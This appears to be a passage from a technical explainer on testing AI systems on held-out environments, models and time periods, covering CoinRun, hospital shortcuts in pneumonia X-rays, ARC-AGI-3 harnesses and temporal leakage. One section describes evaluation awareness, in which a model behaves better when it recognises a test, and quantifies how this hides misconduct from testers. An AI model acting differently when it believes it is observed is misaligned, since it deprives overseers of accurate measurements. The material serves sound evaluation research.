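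A detector can fail on a new model much as the lookup failed on new sources. Suppose a lie detector reads a model's internal activity and gives honest answers an average score of 0.3 and lies an average of 0.7, so its developers set the alarm threshold at 0.5. If every score is 0.3 higher on a new model, the typical honest answer scores 0.6 and sets off the alarm. The detector still ranks lies above honest answers as well as it did before, so a measure that depends only on ranking, such as AUC, would not change. A test on new models should therefore also report errors at the threshold fixed in development. The developers could correct the shift using a few answers known to be honest, but the test would then measure a detector adjusted to each new model.

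Prasad and colleagues used two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to spot shortcuts. These judges are audit tools of a kind, and their accuracy might depend on the target because some of the agents belonged to the same two model families. The study found that neither judge was significantly more lenient towards its own family. The estimated effects were −0.8 percentage points for Claude and +2.5 for GPT, and both uncertainty ranges included zero. A third judge, GLM-5.2, from a family with no agent in the study, agreed with the other two on 93.5% and 96.4% of runs.

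This is reassuring about favouritism, but it isn't a holdout gap, because nobody fitted the judges to some agents and then tested them on others. Unlike a typical auditor, the judges also knew which shortcut each dataset contained and saw the scores on the hidden test, where a program that relied on the shortcut did much worse.

A test on new models can also reuse familiar templates, as the test on new databases in CSS very probably did. If developers build a lie detector on false answers to trivia questions and test it on another company's model with more trivia questions, a good score shows that it detects that kind of lie in a new model. Testing it on a new model that conceals sabotage in a long coding task changes both the target and the task family. If the detector fails there, the developers would also need to test it on familiar lies from new models and on new lies from familiar models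 to find out which change caused the failure.

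## Testing in environments never trained in

When a system does the same task in a new environment, the correct answers stay the same, but the system has to reach them under different conditions. The input may look different, the available actions may have changed, or the system may see less of its own earlier work. It fails if it learned to rely on something that was true only in the old environment. Estimating how often this happens requires testing in many environments. Computer games can supply thousands, but it is hard to add more hospitals to a test.

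### Thousands of game levels

Researchers used to train and test most game-playing agents on the same levels, so an agent could do well by memorising them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin, to separate training from testing. A program generates the levels and can make a practically unlimited number of them. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels, for the same total number of steps, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. They repeated this with RandomMazes, in which the agent sees only the part of the maze around it.

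The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | CoinRun: training levels | CoinRun: new levels | RandomMazes: training levels | RandomMazes: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |

The same generator produced the training and test levels, so neither set is harder on average, and the difference between the two scores is a good estimate of the holdout gap. In CoinRun, the gap fell from 33 points with 100 training levels to 13 with 1,000 and less than half a point with 16,000. In the mazes, it was still 12 points with 16,000 levels and disappeared only at 128,000. The number of training environments needed to close the gap therefore depends heavily on the task.

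A small gap alone doesn't show that an agent is good. A simpler neural network trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels had a gap of 1.7 points, but it solved 87.6% of new levels, about 10 points less than the network in the table. Its gap was small partly because it also did worse on the levels it had trained on.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the design to 16 games, called Procgen. Agents overfit small training sets in almost all of them, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. In another experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order and moved on only after succeeding, much as in the older Atari benchmark. They became competent at the first several levels of most games, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing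 that applied to the game in general.

None of these tests held out a game. Each agent trained on one game and was tested on new levels with the same rules, controls and goal. Cobbe and colleagues sometimes call the levels environments, but by the definitions used here a new level is closer to a new instance within a known environment. The same is true of new rooms in ALFWorld's official test. An agent that has mastered 16,000 CoinRun levels has not practiced navigating a maze. All 16 Procgen games use the same set of actions and the same image size, so researchers could train one agent on 15 of them and test it on the last, but each training run would test only one new game.

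### Hospitals that a model can recognise

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested image classifiers on 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. They trained one model on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), one on those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and one on both. At these two sites, they kept all of each patient's images on the same side of the split, which rules out the entity leakage described in the previous section. They used the third site, a network in Indiana, only to test these models.

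The table gives the AUC for detecting pneumonia.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sites scored 0.931 on new patients from those sites and 0.815 in Indiana. Zech and colleagues suspected that it had learned to recognise the hospital. They trained another network to do only that, and it identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in a corner of the X-ray to show left or right. But in a sample of NIH images, most small regions were enough on their own for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

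Recognising the hospital helps because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Suppose a system ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If p is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and q is the share of the other images that come from NIH, its AUC is

(p + q)/2,

counting a tie within one hospital as half right. In the combined test set, p is about 92% and q about 80%, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for such a system.

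The 0.931 score includes many comparisons between a sick patient at one hospital and a healthy patient at the other, which the model can get right by recognising the hospital. Within Mount Sinai alone, the same model scored 0.805, and within NIH it scored 0.733, both below its 0.815 in Indiana. The model may therefore detect pneumonia about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai and NIH, and the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 may have occurred only because recognising the hospital no longer helped. With only 39 pneumonia cases in Indiana, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885, so a moderate real loss is also possible.

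Comparing models within a column of the table gives a better estimate of the environment gap, because the test images stay the same. On Mount Sinai's images, the model trained there beat the one trained at NIH by 0.107. On NIH's images, the NIH model beat the Mount Sinai model by 0.033. These comparisons are still imperfect, because Mount Sinai supplied about ten times as many pneumonia cases for training as NIH. Mount Sinai also labeled X-rays more liberally, counting one as positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so the same image could have had a different correct label at another site.

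To isolate the shortcut, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. A model trained on the set with a 5% pneumonia rate at both hospitals scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. A model trained on the set with rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH scored 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who compared the five models only on patients from the training hospitals would have picked the one with the lowest score in Indiana.

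Dividing the data by hospital may be too coarse. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the emergency department or the inpatient wards. The researchers found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia rates also differed between the departments, so a model built for one hospital could still predict pneumonia by recognizing the department rather than signs of the disease.

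### Leaving out one site at a time

When there are only a few sites, researchers can hold out each in turn. With k sites, they train k systems, each on all sites but one, and test each system on the site it missed. If D₋ₑ is the training data without site e, the average score is

(1/k) · Σₑ s(D₋ₑ, e),

where s is the score on the missing site. It is better to publish all k scores than only this average, because one bad hospital can disappear among several good ones. The average also tends to be slightly pessimistic about a final system trained on all k sites, which will have seen one more.

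The remaining difficulty is choosing a system's settings without using the missing site. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a testbed for comparing methods meant to carry over to new sites, or "domains". In one of its seven datasets, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Researchers using DomainBed can choose settings by checking results on spare images from the training domains, by holding out each training domain in turn, or by checking results on images from the test domain. The last option shows what a method could achieve with ideal settings, but it leaks information from the test.

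Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training, when done carefully, did as well as the best specialised methods. Ordinary training pools all the domains and minimises the average error. Much of the apparent progress in earlier papers may have come from differences in settings and experimental conditions. They argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The rule matters for the five pneumonia models because choosing between them using spare images from known hospitals favours a model that recognises hospitals, while testing on a hospital held out from training would penalise it.

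Many researchers nevertheless use the first rule. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) compares a new method with 18 others in DomainBed and describes setting aside 20% of each training domain for validation. It also reports that the published code and random seeds did not reproduce the published results, because they produced different settings from those originally tried.

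*WILDS* reported similarly discouraging results on more realistic data. Existing methods designed for shifts between training and test data did not remove the performance gaps that ordinary training left. Collecting data from more sites is a more direct remedy. CoinRun shows that adding environments can work when they are easy to generate, but a hospital network can't create new hospitals to collect data from. The certification method of Wu and colleagues doesn't solve this problem either, because it covers only a range of environments specified in advance.

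### Unfamiliar games for language models

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark that holds out games. Each environment is a small turn-based game on a coloured grid, and the player isn't given instructions or told the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed on first exposure.

The 135 games fall into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. Another 55 are semi-private. The Foundation uses them to test models through the companies' online services, so there is a small risk that they leak. The last 55 are fully private and used for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones, and the Foundation deliberately made them different in kind.

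Experience with the two earlier versions prompted this design. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code. The Foundation took this as strong evidence that such puzzles were well represented in the training data. It also worried that developers could generate millions of similar puzzles to train on, and that a private puzzle would then be little more than another instance of a familiar kind.

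The Foundation has a practical test for whether two games are distinct. If one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar. In symbols, with L for program length, this means

L(A and B) ≤ ½ · [L(A) + L(B)].

This test is lenient. Suppose two games each need a 200-line solution and share 150 of those lines. A program that solves both needs 250 lines, 37.5% fewer than the 400 in two separate programs, so the games pass as distinct. If every solution is already as short as possible, only games with practically the same solution can fail. The Foundation also reviewed each concept before development, so the games may still be as varied as it intended, but this test alone would not establish that.

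Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. If a typical good human player takes h actions to complete a level and the model takes a actions, the model gets (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit. The Foundation stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, so a model that finished every level just before the limit would score only about 4%. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.50%, which means it completed very few levels.

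### The harness is part of the environment

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the low scores came partly from the harness. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and summaries of long conversations (compaction). Turning on these two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

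These features belong to the environment under the rule that separates targets from environments, because the same moves win the game with or without them. The features do show the model more of its own earlier work.

The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses OpenAI's compaction. The table shows four of the six levels of reasoning effort ARC Prize tested.

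| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, % | Provider Adapter, % |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

At maximum effort, the model scored 35.9 points lower with the Standard harness. That difference combines two effects. The Standard harness is less familiar to a model trained with its reasoning preserved, and it also gives the model less information, so even a model trained with that harness might score lower. To separate the effects, OpenAI would have to both train and test a model with the Standard harness, as Yang and colleagues did for text-to-SQL.

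The second column is relevant for a company that will run Astra with OpenAI's own memory features, while the first is for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, and mixing them produces large errors. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in under two months.

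In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The gain over its predecessor's best score with the same setup would be only 0.1 points if the result came from the Provider Adapter, but more than 37 points if it came from the Standard harness.

### How much new games prove

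Astra's scores are much better evidence of adaptation to new environments than a score on new CoinRun levels, because each game Astra played has its own rules and goal. Astra with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which random trial and error could not have achieved.

But the games have a common format, and a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar artificial games. A private game would then have new rules but a familiar general design, somewhat like a new level for an agent trained on thousands of others. The Foundation tries to keep systems prepared specifically for the benchmark out of its official results, but outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's training data. No published evidence shows that OpenAI trained Astra on such games. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and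 don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

An earlier experiment shows that transfer to new games can be uneven. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the whole public set. One harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game but left it at 0% on a fifth. The Foundation concludes that success with a specially designed harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. But neither of these two games was among the three targets, so the result looks more like transfer that works on some unseen games and fails on others. Averaging the two scores would give 48.6% and hide this difference.

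Agents that do office work usually face interface changes less drastic than a new game, such as a website moving a menu or a company replacing one search tool with another. Lv and colleagues made a change of this kind when they gave their agents renamed tools. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that such changes should be tested separately from changes in what the agent remembers, since a product redesign often alters both at once.

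### When a model can recognise the test

All these designs assume that the test environments represent the environments of real use. That assumption fails if a model can tell the two apart, much as the pneumonia model could tell the hospitals apart, and behaves differently in each. The ability to tell testing from real use is called evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share u of cases when it takes the situation for real and in a share r when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises a share t of the tests, the tests will show a misconduct rate of

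t · r + (1 − t) · u.

In real use the rate is f · r + (1 − f) · u, where f is the share of real situations that the model mistakes for tests, r is the rate when it thinks it is being tested, and u is the rate when it doesn't. If u is 10%, r is zero and f is 2%, the real rate is 9.8%. If the model recognises 20.6% of the tests, the measured rate is 7.9%, which is a modest underestimate. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate is 1%.

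The 20.6% figure was measured in the OpenAI training run described earlier, and it counts only samples in which the model stated that it was being evaluated. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blog thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

Adding more test environments doesn't correct this error. A thousand recognisable tests can give a precise estimate of the model's behaviour in recognisable tests, but they are not a fair sample of deployment. Testers can at least check how recognisable their tests are, using the method that exposed the hospital shortcut. They can train a separate classifier on records of tests and real use, then see whether it can tell new records apart. If it does so easily, the model under test may be able to as well. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that the model can't, because a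 more capable model might detect clues the classifier missed.

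## Testing on material newer than the training data

Outsiders can't search most commercial models' training data, but they usually know roughly when that data ended, and they always know when the model came out. A temporal holdout uses test questions written after either date, so they can't have been copied into the training data.

### Stored solutions to contest problems

Programming contests suit this design because every problem has a public date. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) used it in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* to test AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs to solve contest problems. AlphaCode learned from public GitHub code and 13,328 contest problems with solutions, all of it online by 14 July 2021. The 117 validation problems appeared between 15 July and 20 September 2021, and the 165 test problems appeared later. Many contestants post their solutions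 online after a contest, so without a cutoff date the GitHub code could have included answers to the test problems.

To check the split, Li and colleagues tested a baseline that can only reuse training solutions. It submits one stored solution from each training problem to every validation problem. It solved 4.1% of the validation problems under a random split and none under the temporal split. If its true success rate under the temporal split had also been 4.1%, it would have had less than a 1% chance of failing all 117 problems. A one-billion-parameter model trained only on GitHub code scored 0.8% under the random split and 0% under the temporal split, but in a set this size that difference is a single problem.

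A stored program can pass another problem's tests only if the two problems require practically the same calculation or the tests are too lenient, so the 4.1% is roughly the share of near-copies. That figure excludes problems that need a well-known algorithm in a new setting, which appear in every new contest. Human contestants also practise on old problems, so the temporal split is a fair test of how AlphaCode would do in the next contest. The split doesn't show that AlphaCode could solve a kind of problem that hadn't appeared in any earlier contest.

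### Benchmarks that keep adding questions

AlphaCode's developers chose their own training data, but Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, applied the same idea to models whose training data they couldn't see. They collected problems from contests on the websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and recorded each contest's date. A tester then uses only problems that came out after a model's cut-off (the stated end of its training data), or after the model's release if the developer doesn't publish a cut-off.

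Some scores fell sharply around these dates. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% of those from September, when the DeepSeek models came out. GPT-4o's scores dropped on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, just after its official cut-off. Mistral's coding model Codestral fell from 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones. The monthly scores are noisy because LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, but the DeepSeek model's drop is too large to be explained by noise.

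Harder problems don't explain the drops in score. GPT-4-Turbo's training data ended in April 2023, before the first LiveCodeBench problem was published, and its scores didn't change drastically over the same months. The drops also occurred mainly on LeetCode problems, while scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable. Training data that included LeetCode but little of AtCoder would produce this pattern.

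*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) is a dated benchmark for coding agents. A program collects bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, with their creation dates and the code changes that resolved them. It keeps a task only if some of the project's new tests fail before the change and pass after it. This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. The benchmark uses 294 of these tasks and runs every model in the same simple harness. Badertdinov and colleagues compared the results with scores on SWE-bench Verified and concluded that contamination may have inflated some scores on that older benchmark. But the new tasks also come from a much wider range of repositories, so the two benchmarks differ in target as well as date.

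A benchmark with dated problems can test new models on unseen material only while somebody keeps adding to it. The version of LiveCodeBench that *USA* (2026) uses has 1,055 problems, but the latest are from April 2025. The last public set of LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder successor, covers July to September 2025, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality. Anyone testing a 2026 model on unseen contest problems has to collect problems from later contests themselves. New tasks are still being added to SWE-rebench and a similar benchmark, SWE-bench-Live.

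### Separating exposure from difficulty

A drop in scores after the training cut-off can mean the model had seen the earlier questions, or that the later ones are harder. A second model can help separate these explanations. In this invented example, both models answer the same questions, and the scores are percentages.

| | Questions from the first half-year | Questions from the second half-year | Drop |
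|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, trained on the first half-year only | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Model B, trained on both half-years | 62 | 58 | 4 |

Model B had seen both sets, so its drop of 4 points reflects a change in difficulty. If difficulty changed equally for both models, exposure explains the rest of Model A's drop:

(60 − 40) − (62 − 58) = 16 points.

This is an estimate of the holdout gap at the level of time. Without exposure, Model A would have scored about 44% on the first half-year.

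The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal difficulty. If the later questions are longer and Model A handles long questions badly, difficulty alone might lower its score by 10 points, and exposure would explain only 10. The similar scores on the first half-year don't show that the models are equally able, since exposure may have raised both. With 200 questions in each half-year, the 16 points also have a sampling standard error of about 7 if the four scores are independent.

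Zhang and Stadie's *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) sets out the general method, known as difference-in-differences. Their comparison model was trained on material from neither period, whereas Model B was trained on material from both. Either kind of comparison model works if its exposure doesn't change at the date in question and if, without leakage, its score would have changed as much as the tested model's. A badly matched comparison model can falsely indicate leakage. When they tested a Qwen model against GPT-5, they found no significant leakage, but using the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the comparison gave a clearly higher estimate.

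### Knowing more about recent months

Exposure to a period can also help a model legitimately. A model asked to forecast an election knows more about the candidates if its training data ended a month before the vote than if it ended a year before. Zhang and Stadie call this recency. They tested five leading models on forecasting questions and compared the Brier score of each answer with that of a crowd of human forecasters on the same question. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

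All the questions were settled at least 30 days after the models' training cut-offs, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061. A tester who compared only early and late scores would have mistaken this for leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that a tester cannot separate recency from leakage using one model's scores, however many questions the model answers.

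Their other solution is to look for a sudden change in score at the training cut-off. General knowledge of events should fade gradually as the questions get further from the training data, while memorised answers stop at the cut-off. On LiveCodeBench, they compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with later models whose cut-offs were in 2025. Like Model B, these later models may have seen problems from the whole period. Relative to the later models, GPT-4o's score fell by 9.0 points at its cut-off, October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its cut-off, April 2024. Neither model showed a significant sudden change at any of the other five dates they tried.

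They also tested the method on planted leakage. They trained two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens (short pieces of text), except that the news-style documents about forecasting questions stated the outcomes for only one copy. One document about a question improved the informed copy's Brier score on that question by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The score did not improve on questions with no documents.

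Even partial leakage improves this score a lot. If a leaked clue moves a forecast halfway from the model's unaided estimate to the true outcome, the error halves and the squared error falls by three-quarters.

The jump at the planted cut-off was 0.052, about twice the true average gain of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the informed copy had learned a bias towards "no", which lowered its score on later questions. The jump therefore combined an inflated score before the cut-off with a depressed one after it, and the same could happen with a commercial model.

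GPT-5.5 is the newest model with a positive result. Its advantage over forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made in real time dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cut-off. However, only 60 questions fell before that date, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller drop of 0.034 that could be chance.

### When scores stay flat

A model may have seen the older questions in training even if its scores don't drop on newer ones. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) re-examined comparisons of scores before and after the training cut-off, which other researchers had made on LiveCodeBench and on LiveBench, another regularly updated benchmark. They had a language model rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing which algorithms solved them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on original problems from after their cut-offs, but their scores no longer dropped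 clearly on the rewritten ones.

The contrast was similar in mathematics and physics. Eight models answered 1,643 difficult questions that a language model had written from research papers. On average, they scored 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their training cut-offs than on questions from earlier papers. When three of these models filled in words missing from the same papers' abstracts, they scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on those published after the cut-off. Those drops are small enough to be chance, but three other models dropped 3.5 to 5.3 points on abstracts from an earlier collection.

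To investigate why the type of question mattered, Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers that were certainly in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and estimated which training documents most influenced each answer. The right paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. The rewritten questions apparently led the model to recall less from the papers.

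This reassures a tester who only wants to know whether memorization inflated a score, but it is a problem for one who treats a flat score as proof that a benchmark was absent from training. Flat scores can also mask a change in difficulty, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that easier papers in recent years may explain the puzzling rise.

### How a date can mislead

Training cut-offs are often vague. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish them to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has no later information. The date may cover only pretraining, while examples from later stages of training contain newer facts. GPT-4o, with an official cut-off of October 2023, normally responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November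 2023, but it gave the correct date when the prompt claimed that its cut-off was November. The answer might have been a guess, since newspapers had already reported plans for the meeting.

The release date is a safer limit than the training cut-off, provided that the developer doesn't later change the model or add recent facts to its system prompt. Each time a developer retrains a model under the same name, the cut-off changes, so a test report needs to state the exact version. Using only questions newer than the release leaves fewer to test on.

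A question can be newer than the training data and still follow an old template. ForecastBench, a large forecasting benchmark, regularly adds new questions. In the version that Paleka and colleagues examined, 4,375 of the 6,402 questions came from databases instead of prediction markets, and these followed only a few templates. About half of the whole benchmark came from one database of armed conflicts and asked whether violence would increase in some region over some period. Next month's question about the same region is new in date and instance but shares its template, and probably its target, with many earlier ones.

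A model with a search tool can find the answer during the test, even if the answer is newer than its training data. Limiting the search to older pages doesn't reliably prevent this, because websites update pages without changing their dates. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo in pages dated January to September 2024, one result mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

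Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because today's search engine selects and ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field would have looked for then. Searching a fixed archive of reliably dated pages with an old or very simple ranking method would avoid most of this problem, but it wouldn't remove information the model learned in training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) therefore treats leakage through the inputs and leakage through the model's weights as separate problems.

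In finance, training and test data can overlap even with an exact cut-off date. If a system learns to predict each share's return over the following month, the return for the last training day depends on prices from the first month of the test period. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends an embargo, a gap between the training and validation periods. In this example, the gap would have to be at least a month.

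### Each user's last click

Some splits let a system train on data newer than its test items, even though they appear to be ordered by time. A recommender system predicts what a user will choose next, and developers often test it by holding out each user's last item. That item is later than the same user's training items, but it may be earlier than other users' training items. If one shopper's last click was in January and the training data contains other shoppers' clicks until June, the system can learn from those later clicks which products became popular after January.

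In *SplitLight*, Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues (2026) present a tool that checks for this. In Diginetica, a dataset of clicks in online shops, the training and test periods overlapped completely under the last-item split, and the tool flagged 89% of the test targets as affected by leakage. They also trained one recommender on six datasets under this split and a split at a single date. The scores are NDCG@10, which is higher when the right item is nearer the top of ten recommendations.

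| Dataset | Last item of each user held out | Split at a single date |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty (product ratings) | 0.057 | 0.035 |
| Diginetica (shop clicks) | 0.166 | 0.144 |
| Dressipi (fashion clicks) | 0.132 | 0.134 |
| MovieLens-1M (film ratings) | 0.186 | 0.091 |
| MovieLens-20M (film ratings) | 0.160 | 0.084 |
| Zvuk (music streaming) | 0.259 | 0.153 |

On Diginetica, where 89% of targets were affected, the score fell by only about an eighth, and on Dressipi it didn't fall. The share of affected targets is therefore a poor guide to how much leakage raises a score. Roth's tables likewise showed only a small average effect from ignoring dates.

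Leakage doesn't fully explain the larger drops either, because splitting by date also changes which users are tested and how far ahead the system has to predict. Visits in Diginetica and Dressipi usually last minutes, so all the test users after the cut are new. In MovieLens-1M, most ratings come from the early months, and the last tenth spans more than two years. A system tested on that tenth has to predict choices much further ahead than it would at a film service that retrains its recommender every week.

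### Forecasting events that are already over

Researchers often test forecasting systems by backtesting, which means asking about past events as if they were still in the future. Even with a reliable cut-off and no search tool, the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 might include the question because its answer is known. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if it was "no". A system that knows when the test takes place can therefore deduce the answer without knowing anything about her health.

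Paleka and colleagues found this problem in existing benchmarks. In one, events had settled at least 3.8% of the questions before their deadlines, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another, at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask that in advance, so a reader can guess that the answer is yes. On one set of yes-or-no questions made from news, even weak classifiers used such clues to reach over 80% accuracy.

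Another approach is to train models only on data from before a chosen date. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examines whether language models can interpret old statements by the US central bank or only remember what happened next. A model that has read the news of 2022 doesn't need to infer from a 2021 statement that inflation will rise. The study compares models from one family with known, successive training cut-offs to see whether each does better on outcomes that its training data could have contained. However, economic data is scarce, and a single year has too few varied outcomes to show whether a model remembers particular quarters.

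### Questions without answers yet

The strictest temporal test uses questions about events that haven't happened yet when the model responds. In live forecasting, testers record the model's probabilities and score them once the outcomes are known. Search tools can't find the outcomes in advance, and testers can't choose questions by their answers. But results take months or years, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one tested.

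A system making live forecasts can still copy them from people. If a prediction market gives an event a 70% chance, a system that repeats this figure will score as well as the market. Paleka and colleagues suggest showing every system the market's forecast and measuring how much each one improves on it.

The outcomes are also correlated. Many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election in November 2024. A system that treated one candidate's victory as certain had roughly an even chance of doing very well on all of them, and the best of many such systems would look like an excellent forecaster. Testers therefore need to repeat the test over separate periods.

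Open problems in mathematics are different because the question may be decades old and only the answer is missing. In September 2026, Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set collected 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in the fixed-budget run. This score is hard to compare with an ordinary benchmark score because nobody knows how many of the problems present methods can solve. Still, each correct solution is strong evidence that the model did not copy a published answer, unless an overlooked paper already contained a solution.

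Such a solution shows that the answer was new, but the method may not have been. Astra could have applied a standard technique that mathematicians had used on a very similar problem, and its training data probably contained many solved problems of the same kind. Researchers could tell whether it had solved a problem from a new template or task family only by comparing its proofs with that earlier work.

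## Reporting results level by level

A benchmark that mixes familiar and unfamiliar questions can rank two systems in either order, depending on the proportion of each. In an invented example, text-to-SQL system A answers 90% of questions correctly when their templates occur in its training data and 40% when they don't, while system B scores 82% and 60%. The table shows their pooled scores on three test sets.

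| Share of questions from known templates | System A, % | System B, % |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.0 | 77.6 |
| 50% | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 64.4 |

System A leads whenever more than about 71% of the questions come from known templates. Neither system changes from row to row, so the pooled score depends on the mix as much as on the system. The mix usually depends on how somebody collected the questions, not on what any user will ask. Anyone who has the separate scores can work out the pooled score for their own mix. They can't work out the separate scores from the pooled score, because a system that scored 80% on both kinds of question would also have a pooled score of 80%.

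### A reporting procedure

Developers can report separate figures without testing every possible combination of levels:

1. State the claim in a sentence that says who will use the system and for what.
2. Name the levels at which that use will differ from the training data.
3. Mark every level as held out, shared or unknown, separately for the fine-tuning and pretraining data.
4. For each level that the claim spans, measure the holdout gap with the other levels matched.
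5. Report each gap, the two scores behind it and the number of groups in the test. Also report the score when all the claim's levels are new at once.

Suppose a company claims that its text-to-SQL system can answer look-up questions at universities whose databases are new to it, even when the questions follow new templates. The claim covers two levels, template and target. The company's test has 600 questions that students at 12 universities asked during one autumn semester. The questions follow 60 templates.

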